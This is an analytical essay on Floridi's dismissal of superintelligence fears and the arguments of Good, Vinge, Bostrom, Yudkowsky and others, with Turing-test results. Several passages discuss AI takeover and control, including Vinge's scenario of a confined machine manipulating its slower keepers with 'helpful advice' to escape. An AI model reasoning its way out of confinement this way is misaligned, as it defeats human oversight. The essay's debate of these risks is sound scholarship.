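# The case against fearing superintelligence: Floridi's critique of the singularity and the replies to it

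## What believers in the singularity claim

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines become more intelligent than people and progress outpaces human understanding. Several mathematicians sketched the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and since about 2014 a number of philosophers, computer scientists and heads of technology companies have treated it as a serious danger. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks the fear is a distraction. In his 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he placed believers in such machines in a "Church of Singularitarians" and compared the future of AI to a dark room in which people imagine monsters when they could turn on the light. These believers disagree about a good deal, including whether the singularity would be a disaster.

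Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do more or less all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Superintelligence is a further stage, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program is neither, because it beats humans at only one task. Recursive self-improvement is one supposed route from AGI to superintelligence, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research.

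### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The usual starting point is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person and could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

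Good made that last point conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He gave no argument in the passage that it would be docile. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

Most of the paper is about brains, because Good believed that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding human thought better. He developed a "subassembly" theory of how groups of neurons work together, and he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what later ones would contain, because machines would be designing them.

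Good (1962) described the steps more concretely in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed to begin with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, people could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. This would start the "explosive" development of science, a term Good defined fairly modestly in a footnote as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He thought machine intelligence probably had no ceiling, but if it did, people would have to settle for machines that are "merely fantastically useful".

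Good was hopeful in these years. In the 1962 essay, the American and Russian machines meet at a summit and decide to merge, and the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good suspected that "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction", because competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

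### From Vinge to Yudkowsky and Soares

Turing had similar ideas before Good. In 1951 he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early arguments). The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

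Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, connected the word "singularity" with superhuman machines. SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry quotes his January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine, where he called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge (1993) explained the idea at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

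Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He extrapolated long exponential trends, above all the falling price of computation, and predicted that machines would reach the human level by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He kept both dates in his 2024 sequel.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the subject more soberly and with much more worry. His *Superintelligence* (2014) rarely uses the word "singularity" and concentrates on control. He argued that the fate of people would come to depend on a superintelligent machine, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Our one advantage, in his view, is that we move first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the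 title literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's, and they ask governments to halt the work by international agreement.

### Where "Singularitarian" came from

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian". According to a later account by Yudkowsky, quoted on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of it and got it. The word had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then restricted it to activists who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work towards it, which excluded people who merely believe a singularity is possible or probable.

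The restriction did not last. Kurzweil titled a chapter of his 2005 book "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", meaning by it his own vision of technology improving the world, and LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* entry records that other writers apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity. Floridi uses it more loosely still, for people who believe in Good's intelligence explosion and in "true AI", the real general intelligence of machines in films. His examples are the public warnings of Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Somebody who campaigns to stop superintelligence is therefore a typical Singularitarian in Floridi's sense, though the opposite of one in the sense of 2000. Few of the people Floridi describes would now call themselves Singularitarians. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to the field, notes that researchers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems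 to pursue the aims people intend) seldom speak of a "singularity" any more.

### Five claims that come apart

Friends and critics of the idea often treat it as a single belief. It contains at least five:

1. Machines will far surpass people in intelligence.
2. The last stretch, from roughly human level to far beyond it, will be fast.
3. People may lose control of such machines.
4. The loss could be as bad as human extinction.
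5. People should do something about it now.

Good's explosion argument is about superiority and speed. His remark about docility raises the question of control, but it leaves open how bad losing control would be and what people should do.

Kurzweil accepts and welcomes both superiority and speed. He expects people to merge with their machines, so whatever surpasses present-day humans will partly consist of their descendants or their own enhanced selves. He grants that the technologies are dangerous, but on balance he looks forward to the singularity, which he expects in 2045.

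Others fear disaster even without an intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, expects AI to transform the economy over a period of years before anything like a runaway. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) nevertheless describes a world that hands more and more decisions to systems pursuing measurable stand-ins for what people want, until people can no longer correct the course. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small, steady improvements in AI could be enough to disempower people, because institutions that no longer need human workers or soldiers lose much of their reason to serve humans. Speed is also a matter of degree. Bostrom distinguished a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate one of months or years, and a slow one of decades or centuries, which he thought the least likely.

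Vinge's main opponent on control was Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon and that they threatened the human status quo, but he thought people could confine them, physically or by rules, and then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment. If masters who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your house, over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also expected that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the rivals.

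People who worry about controlling ultraintelligent machines fear that the machines will be indifferent to humans rather than malicious, according to Eden (2016) in *The Singularity Controversy*. Eden, a computer scientist who has edited a volume of essays by believers and critics, reports that nearly all careful writers reject the picture in Floridi's essay, in which the machines behave "like Terminator" and enslave humanity.

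Losing control would not necessarily mean extinction. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes two ways a society of intelligent programs might grow. An inward explosion turns a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. People outside would soon understand nothing of what was happening, and it might look to them like one more curious physical process. An outward explosion takes in more and more matter. People outside then compete for resources with something cleverer than they are, and lose. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility but doubted that it was the most frightening, given the various ways humans treat animals.

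Believers disagree most sharply about what to do. In 1965 Good wanted a superintelligent machine built early, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build one. Vinge thought prohibition hopeless because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought people could influence only the conditions under which the singularity starts. In 2000 Yudkowsky was working to bring superintelligences about, though he already conceded that they might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, in which case "we get broken up into spare atoms". His view of what people should do has changed much more since then than his beliefs about how far and how fast machines could outgrow us.

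### Eden's three marks

The five claims group people by what they fear and recommend. The versions of the singularity itself can be sorted by three features. According to Eden, every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which for Good is intelligence, for Kurzweil is the computation that a fixed sum of money buys, and for others is economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history after which earlier experience is no guide. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, past which no outside observer can see, and he counts both a takeoff of a few hours and a transition over decades as discontinuous. He uses "superintelligence" to mean intelligence so far above ours that measures such as IQ become meaningless. An earlier definition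 by Eden and his co-editors took superintelligence for granted and did not list it. The philosopher David Thorstad uses that earlier definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where the hypothesis is that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity.

Von Neumann's remark describes acceleration and discontinuity but, as Vinge noticed, it apparently concerns ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman minds. Vinge would not count that as a singularity, because he considered superhuman intelligence essential to one. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration, and even superintelligence as the next evolutionary step, but rejects discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, there is no reason to think this step more important than the earlier appearances of complex systems. Christiano's gradual scenario is harder to classify. It could end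 in superintelligence, and over a few decades it might well amount to a discontinuity in Eden's broad sense, without a single tipping point.

Accounts with all three marks can still describe very different futures, depending on who becomes superintelligent. Eden separates a singularity of artificial intelligence, usually a grim one, from a singularity of enhanced humans, usually a happy one, and complains that the press mixes them up. Kurzweil's is of the second kind. Enhancing humans can also look grim, though. Vinge hoped at first that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer route, but gave up that hope when he considered what a small enhanced elite, with competitive instincts millions of years old, might do to everyone else.

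Hutter uses "singularity" in a strict mathematical sense, to mean infinite change in finite time. He quotes an argument of Yudkowsky's for how this could happen. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research once they reach the human level. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Because the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal infinity. He also points out that this is an explosion of speed, and that thinking faster is not the same as thinking better. He defines an intelligence explosion more loosely, as a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level.

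Yudkowsky gave a related warning in a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published. He distinguished three schools of singularity thought, based on accelerating change, an unpredictable future and Good's feedback loop. Their strong claims conflict, though milder versions support one another. Dating events by extending a smooth curve, as Kurzweil does with 2045, assumes that superhuman minds will not bend the curve, but Good's feedback loop would bend it. And if Vinge was right that nobody can see past the event, nobody can draw the curve beyond it either.

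## Floridi's argument for dismissing the apocalypse

Floridi has published the argument several times, with changes in wording. He first set it out in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (the initials stand for "humanity at large"), published in an American Philosophical Association newsletter in spring 2015. The Financial Times published a newspaper version, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, in January 2016, and the online magazine Aeon published *Should we be afraid of AI?* that May. The fullest freely available version is *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). In it, Floridi refers to "the preface to this book", so he probably drafted it for *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2023.

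### Three dogmas

According to Floridi, Singularitarians hold three dogmas: that artificial ultraintelligence is coming, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that people alive now have a primary responsibility to prevent the singularity or, failing that, to make sure it is benign. This looks to Floridi like an end-times religion, in which good fights evil and those who act before it is too late are saved. None of the three dogmas is about speed, which matters so much to I. J. Good.

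Floridi later broadened the first dogma. In 2015 it was that superintelligence is "likely to happen in the foreseeable future", and the Aeon essay kept the word "likely". In 2022 he wrote "likely or at least not impossible", and he granted that only some believers expect it in the foreseeable future. The later wording includes everyone who thinks the chance is small but worth preparing for. Read literally, it also includes Floridi, who agrees that ultraintelligence is not impossible. He presumably means a live possibility rather than a merely logical one. But then he and the believers disagree about how likely it is, and "dogma" is an odd word for an estimate of probability.

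Floridi also comes close to accepting the second dogma. If an ultraintelligence appeared, he writes, "we would be in deep trouble", and he corrects Hawking for saying only "could". In the Financial Times he agreed with Hawking about what full AI could do to the human race, and added that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse could do the same. This makes him more pessimistic about such a machine than Drexler, who thought people could confine one and use it safely. Floridi's argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether anyone is likely to build one.

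### AItheists and the middle position

Floridi calls the opposite camp AItheists. In his account, they argue that AI is just computers, and that computers are just Turing machines, versions of Turing's abstract model of step-by-step calculation. They say Turing machines are syntactic engines, which rearrange symbols by rules without access to what the symbols mean, and so cannot think, know or be conscious. They conclude that there is no genuine AI, so AI causes no problems and people can relax and enjoy their gadgets. Floridi's main example of an AItheist is the American philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room argument (1980) imagines someone who follows rules for handling Chinese characters well enough to pass for a speaker without understanding a word.

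Floridi accepts most of this chain. He wrote in the Financial Times that a Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse". In 2015 he said he agreed with much of Searle's view, although Searle, reviewing his book *The Fourth Revolution*, had accused him of believing in true AI. But Floridi rejects the step from "no genuine AI" to "nothing to discuss". Mindless machines have already changed friendship, privacy, science and war, and he thinks philosophers should attend to these changes.

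In the 2015 and 2022 texts, Floridi calls true AI logically possible but "utterly implausible". By logically possible he means only that it involves no contradiction. He argues that nobody has any idea how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. In 2022 he compared it to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, which is logically possible, but "it is not going to happen". Experts who say "not yet" disappoint him, because he thinks people should panic at once if Terminator is merely a long way off. His own position moved from saying true AI was very unlikely to saying it will never happen, while the claim he attributes to believers became weaker.

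This forecast seems too confident, because if nobody understands intelligence well enough to say how to build it, it is hard to see how anyone can be sure that present methods won't come close. In *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, Simeone (2022) compares Floridi with Bostrom and finds that they disagree about how to handle this uncertainty. Floridi wants a future to be plausible before he discusses it seriously, while Bostrom thinks the uncertainty remains whether or not people assign probabilities to it, and that refusing to assign them would "just hide it from view".

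Floridi also criticises both churches for arguing over whether machines can think, a question Turing called "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But a little later Floridi answers the question himself, saying that machines are not conscious or intelligent and do not know things the way people do. This puts his "boring middle" much closer to the AItheists than to the Singularitarians.

### The argument in five steps

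Floridi does not number his premises. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. Believers support their view only with conditionals, bare possibilities and the extrapolation of past growth.
2. Present machines have no intelligence at all, so improving them will not produce any.
3. These machines succeed through data, computing power and surroundings that people have adapted to them.
4. So nothing is emerging that could dominate humanity.
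5. Meanwhile, real harms need the attention that the apocalypse takes up.

The conclusion is that any apocalyptic vision of AI "can be disregarded". In 2015 it was "just silly".

Premise 1 concerns the reasons believers give for expecting ultraintelligence. "If ultraintelligence came, we would be in trouble" is true but gives no reason to expect it. "It could happen" is also true of absurd things, such as Bertrand Russell's teapot orbiting the sun. Believers also cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi replies that exponential curves often flatten, and illustrates this with a joke about turkeys that outgrow the planet. In the Financial Times he added that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may clean better every year but will never book itself a holiday with its owner's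 credit card.

This is a thin survey of the other side. Floridi mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, only in a footnote, where he recommends a review that explains their limits. He quotes Good's feedback loop in full but never examines how it is supposed to work; he answers that the machine needed to start it will not arrive. Even a complete survey would show only that believers had failed to make their case, not that they are wrong. Floridi addresses this by putting the burden of proof on them. He asks for something in "our current and foreseeable understanding of computer science" that makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible.

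Premise 2 goes further and gives a positive reason to expect no superintelligence. Floridi says smart technologies have "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and adding zeros to zero still gives zero. He adds, crediting the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that climbing to the top of a tree is not a first step to the moon. His example of the state of the art is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to grow smarter by talking to people on Twitter in March 2016. Users taught it to praise Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Floridi says it worked no better than a paper towel, soaking up whatever people poured on it. Tay is a fair example of a bad chatbot, but it was six years old in 2022, and the much more capable language model GPT-3 gets only a passing mention.

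### Agency without intelligence

The third premise rests on Floridi's most original idea, that agents can succeed without intelligence. In his sense, an agent acts on its surroundings, learns from the results and can change its own rules in response. A river is not an agent, because it carves a valley but learns nothing from doing so. Until recently, any agent that succeeded at hard tasks had some biological intelligence, even if only a dog's. Now, Floridi claims, "agency has irreversibly and successfully divorced intelligence". *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his talks, calls this "a decoupling of successful agency from intelligence".

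Floridi still considers the technology important, and calls it a fourth revolution in how people see themselves. Copernicus moved humans from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the living world, and Freud from the centre of rationality. After Turing, humans are no longer the only agents who process information and get things done. A short BBC film about the idea annoyed Floridi because it ended by equating "better at accomplishing tasks" with "better at thinking".

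Floridi argues that machines can succeed without understanding partly because people have enveloped the world, filling it with sensors and data until it suits machines. He attributes the rest of their success to computing. In his account, the Go program AlphaGo beat the world's best player only because it could use a database of about 30 million moves and play thousands of games against itself. Its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone, and he likens it to a pair of knives that sharpen each other. AlphaZero is an awkward case for his argument, however, because it had no human games to draw on, and nobody had rearranged the world to suit it beyond giving it the rules of a board game.

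In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi gave a better illustration for systems that handle language and images. A person and an AI system sit on opposite sides of a transparent screen and assemble a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *School of Athens*. The person sees sky, buildings and faces. On the system's side every piece is white, and it fits the pieces together by shape alone, over millions of steps. Anyone watching the picture emerge will be strongly tempted to think that whoever is assembling it understands it. Floridi's point is that you cannot tell from a finished puzzle which method produced it. That seems right, but it also means that the finished puzzle cannot show that understanding is absent. To show that, Floridi needs Searle's argument about syntax, which he adopts almost unchanged.

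### What carries the conclusion

Floridi asserts premise 4 more than he argues for it. He wrote in the Financial Times that "No AI version of Godzilla is about to enslave us", and in 2022 that "there are no monsters" in the dark room. In the 2022 text, he says the difference between AlphaZero and a human player is the same as the difference between a dishwasher and a person at the sink, and concludes that apocalyptic visions "can be disregarded". To reach that conclusion, he has to assume that only a machine with real intelligence could come to dominate anyone.

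The assumption is natural if domination means what the machines do in *Terminator*, where they become conscious and want things. But Floridi also holds that machines do more and more things better than people "without thinking", and he does not say in the 2022 text which things will remain exceptions. If machines came to plan, persuade and break into computer networks better than people, they might do great damage without understanding anything. Enveloping could limit what machines can do if they only ever succeeded in environments people had prepared for them, but Floridi does not use it to set such a limit.

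Floridi's conclusion therefore depends on the claims that no machine intelligence is on the way and that without it there is no danger of domination. His account of data and enveloping defends the first claim, since AlphaGo would otherwise look like a counterexample. His complaint about believers' reasoning determines who has the burden of proof. The appeal to real harms, such as billions of people lacking safe water, might justify spending less time on ultraintelligence, but it doesn't show whether a dangerous machine is coming.

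Much of the rest is rhetoric, and some of it is funny. Floridi suggests that Kurzweil chose 2029 for true AI because it falls just after his eightieth birthday, and he compares precautions against the singularity to carrying a wooden stake in case of vampires. His talk of "churches" is also rhetoric, because calling a belief a faith describes how people hold it but does little to show whether it is true.

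### The aubergine bet

Floridi attached a wager to his argument. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had said many people in AI thought a computer was close to passing the Turing test within five years. In this test a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2015 Floridi promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018. He wondered whether Gates, Hawking, Musk or Schmidt would accept the bet, each choosing a food they disliked. No program won, and in 2022 he still saw "no sign of a real winner".

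Floridi treated these failures as evidence of stagnation, writing in the Financial Times that "so far there has been no progress". He quoted one contestant's reply to a judge, who had said that a car could not fit in a parking space because "it" was too small and asked what was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. The Next Web's *Just because robots can’t enslave us today* (2016) objected that this was a single answer from the 2014 contest, not the 2015 one, and that the same program had scored 107 out of a possible 120 points.

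Language models soon did much better. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test in which GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human participants and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In their controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), participants talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time.

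Both studies used an easier version of the test, with one conversation at a time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, went back to Turing's three-party format. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then had to pick the human. Some of the models had a bare instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also had a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and rarely writes more than a few words. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine this often:

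| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the actual humans. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor LLaMa passed reliably, because the undergraduates could tell both from their fellow students. The conversations were short and mostly undemanding. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in about 12%. The few who said something bizarre, or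 told the witness to ignore its instructions, were right most often.

None of this refutes Floridi on his own terms. He compared the Turing test to a driving test, which an unsafe driver may still pass, and Jones and Bergen likewise conclude that it measures how humanlike a system seems and does not directly test intelligence. He also won his bet, but his forecast held up less well. In 2022 he cited the Turing test and the Loebner Prize as signs of the state of AI "for any realistically foreseeable future", and he said that programs kept failing with tricks from the sixties. Three years later, both models with the persona clearly beat ELIZA, which relies on such tricks, in both groups.

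### Floridi's view since 2025

Floridi has not changed his conclusion. In the Public Seminar interview, he called the singularity "akin to astrology" and said that Searle was still right. He recommended answering believers with jokes, because an astrophysicist who debates an astrologer gives the astrologer credibility. One of his suggestions was to point out how AI struggles with simple tasks. Yet he also accepted that people can no longer tell a chatbot's writing from a person's, and said that nothing about the underlying process can be inferred from this. In 2016 he had cited chatbots' failures against the believers, and by 2025 he was also arguing that chatbots' success would not support the believers' case.

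Floridi made similar arguments in interviews in 2026. In TPI's *Qual è la morale dell’Intelligenza artificiale* in April, he said that a dishwasher washes dishes better than he does but does not "know" how to wash, and that the same holds for a system that can diagnose a tumour. In Scienza in rete's *L’intelligenza artificiale come progetto umano. Intervista a Luciano Floridi*, he dismissed talk of AI enslaving humanity or saving the environment as sensationalism, but called AI a revolutionary technology and an "active tool" with wide room to operate autonomously. The headline of an interview by Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*, quotes him as saying that people should not try to stop AI but adopt it intelligently and critically.

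In October 2026 Adnkronos' *Floridi sull'AI* asked Floridi whether the fundamental question was how intelligent AI would become or who would control the computing power. He replied that the first question was already settled by the facts, because language models had shown that a system can solve problems without being intelligent. He calls this *agere sine intelligere*, acting without understanding. He said the next systems would be better still but would also lack understanding. It is hard to imagine any performance that would count against this claim, and Floridi himself had complained that Singularitarianism is irrefutable. The claim may still be true, but it gives no assurance about the harm a machine can do, because that harm depends on the machine's performance and the claim is compatible with any level of performance.

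His account of the believers has become harsher. In 2015 and again in 2022, he liked to think that a sincere sense of urgency moved them. *Così l’AI ci salverà dall’Apocalisse che ci ha appena annunciato*, a September 2026 commentary in Il Riformista, reports that he now speaks of hype and a marketing operation. The headline of *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, a 2026 interview from Brazil's Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, quotes him as adding vested interests and greed. In November he told Italpress (*IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa*, 2026) that there is a "good fear" of AI, because it is an extremely powerful tool. The real fears, he said, concern who controls what, the data and the environmental impact.

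## Whether possibility and past growth are grounds for expecting it

Floridi starts from the premise that believers in ultraintelligence have no evidence for it, only conditional claims, bare possibilities and extrapolations from past growth. Some of his objections are logically sound. But believers had more grounds for their view in 2022 than he acknowledged, and they have more now.

### Horsemen and teapots

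Floridi agrees that an ultraintelligence would mean deep trouble if it appeared, but this gives no reason to believe that one will appear. He points out that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse would also mean deep trouble, and nobody makes plans for them.

Floridi's complaint is fair against writers who say only what would happen if superintelligence arrived, but the more careful believers also estimate how likely it is. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes writers who think advanced AI is bound to transform society from those who think it probably will. It counts Bostrom among the more cautious because his 2009 forecast depended on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain. His estimates may be wrong, but nobody has a comparable estimate for the arrival of the four horsemen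 of the apocalypse, to which Floridi compares superintelligence.

Floridi's comparison with Russell's teapot is sharper. Russell imagined a china teapot in orbit between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to reveal. Nobody could disprove it, but he thought it would be nonsense to demand belief on that ground. Floridi calls the singularity a case of "teapotism". That is a fair criticism of anyone who argues "you can't prove it won't happen", but the two cases are otherwise not much alike. Russell deliberately made his teapot undetectable, so no observation could count for or against it, whereas researchers can and do test how close machines are to human abilities. We also have good reason to think that no one has put a teapot into that orbit, while several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

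Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, made a comparison similar to Floridi's teapot in 2026. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he would rank human extinction through AI with the possibility that "aliens might land tomorrow". We can't exclude it, but it seems unlikely and nobody runs around worrying about it. Kaplan's comparison is about the danger, while Floridi's is about whether the machine will ever exist. According to Mounk, Kaplan has at times argued that we may already have something like AGI. Someone who accepts that view has already given up Floridi's doubt about the machine's existence, which the teapot was supposed to support.

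### What kind of "could"

Floridi contrasts two uses of "could". One is "I could be sick tomorrow", said by someone who already feels unwell. The other is "I could be a butterfly that dreams it's a human being". He thinks the claim that ultraintelligence could arise uses the word in the second way.

The contrast leaves out a middle step. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, so a married bachelor is logically impossible. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Travel faster than light is logically possible, but physicists think the laws of nature forbid it. Something is practically possible if people could bring it about with means they have, or could plausibly get in the period under discussion. A city on Mars breaks no law of nature, but nobody could build one this decade.

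The best evidence that something is physically possible is an actual example of it, and the next best is a well-tested theory that permits it. Showing that it is practically possible requires partial successes, falling costs, and a method whose results improve as people put more effort into it.

Floridi recalls with some exasperation a colleague who argued that people had once wrongly thought flying impossible, so they might be wrong about true AI as well. Floridi replied that the argument would work just as well for anything else, such as being immortal. He is right that it proves nothing. But there was always better evidence for flight than for immortality, because birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, while nobody has ever met an immortal human. Well before 1903, the open question was therefore whether people could build a machine that could fly, and gliders and light engines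 gradually showed that they could.

The colleague's argument does give us some reason to distrust people who say that a technology will never come. The philosopher Don Howard, who thinks Elon Musk's warnings about AI are wrong, cites a 1937 report on technological trends, commissioned by President Roosevelt. It missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, although the scientific and technical basis for nearly all of its omissions already existed. Howard concludes that we should distrust forecasts of a singularity. But the report's mistake was to leave out technologies that were later developed, so the example counts at least as much against a forecast that there will be no singularity.

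The human brain is the equivalent of the bird for intelligence. It is a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so the laws of nature evidently allow general intelligence. It is less certain that they allow it in a computer. Fisher and Severini cite Searle and the philosopher Colin McGinn for the view that intelligence may depend on something peculiar to biology. They add, following Bostrom, that even then superintelligent brains would be possible, perhaps by modifying biological ones.

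There is no example of intelligence far beyond the human level, and the evidence that it is possible is indirect. No known law of nature limits intelligence to our level. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food a hunter-gatherer could find, and engineered systems have neither constraint. Transistors also work tens of millions of times faster than neurons. These facts make ultraintelligence physically plausible, but they are weaker evidence than birds were for the possibility of flying machines.

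Floridi compares general intelligence to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe. For some problems, mathematicians can work out how many steps a given method needs, and the number is too large to be feasible. Nobody has made a similar estimate for general intelligence, and the brain does whatever it does within a human lifetime. Floridi could answer that the brain is not doing what a computer does, but then his argument rests on Searle's claim about syntax and meaning, and the comparison adds nothing to it.

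### Whether anyone knows how to begin

The remaining question is practical possibility. Floridi's 2022 objection, that nobody has any idea how to begin, was once strongest here. Earlier believers were sometimes remarkably casual about this question. Fisher and Severini quote Vinge's 1983 column, in which he said that the process leading to the singularity "cannot yet be predicted" and that this was "not important".

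Since then a candidate method has appeared that does not require understanding the brain. Developers train a very large neural network to predict text, using as much data and computing power as they can get. They then train it further by trial and error on problems whose answers they can check. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made this method central to his case in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in autumn 2026. He argues that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 "in every way", that the process that produced the improvement will soon produce GPT-7, 8 and 9, and that if the models keep improving, they will at some point exceed people.

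People are also now trying to build it. Howard claimed in 2017 that no one was building a "universal" AI, because the market wants systems for specific tasks and a general one has no cost advantage. This was doubtful even then, since the founders of DeepMind had set out in 2010 to build general intelligence. By November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang was announcing that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. The article also mentions an Anthropic mathematician who believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, while working with the company's model Claude, though nobody had verified the proof.

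Wang's announcement is weak evidence that the method will succeed. Floridi warned in 2022 that the last people to ask whether something is possible are those with abundant financial reasons to say yes, and Wang is an executive at a company that sells AI. However, Wang also warned that people might lose control, which would be unusual in an advertisement. The companies' work does show that "no idea how we might begin" is no longer true, since people now have a definite idea, though nobody knows how far it will take them.

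If by "true AI" Floridi means a machine with an inner life, like the ones in films, there is still no accepted idea of how to make or recognise one. But Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and the dispute about danger concerns a machine that meets his definition. Floridi's critics therefore need only show that better performance is coming, and they usually do so by pointing to past growth.

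### Turkeys

Moore's law used to be the favourite example of believers in the singularity. Floridi objects that transistors can only shrink so far before they melt, and that by 2016 the doubling of transistor counts had already become hard to sustain.

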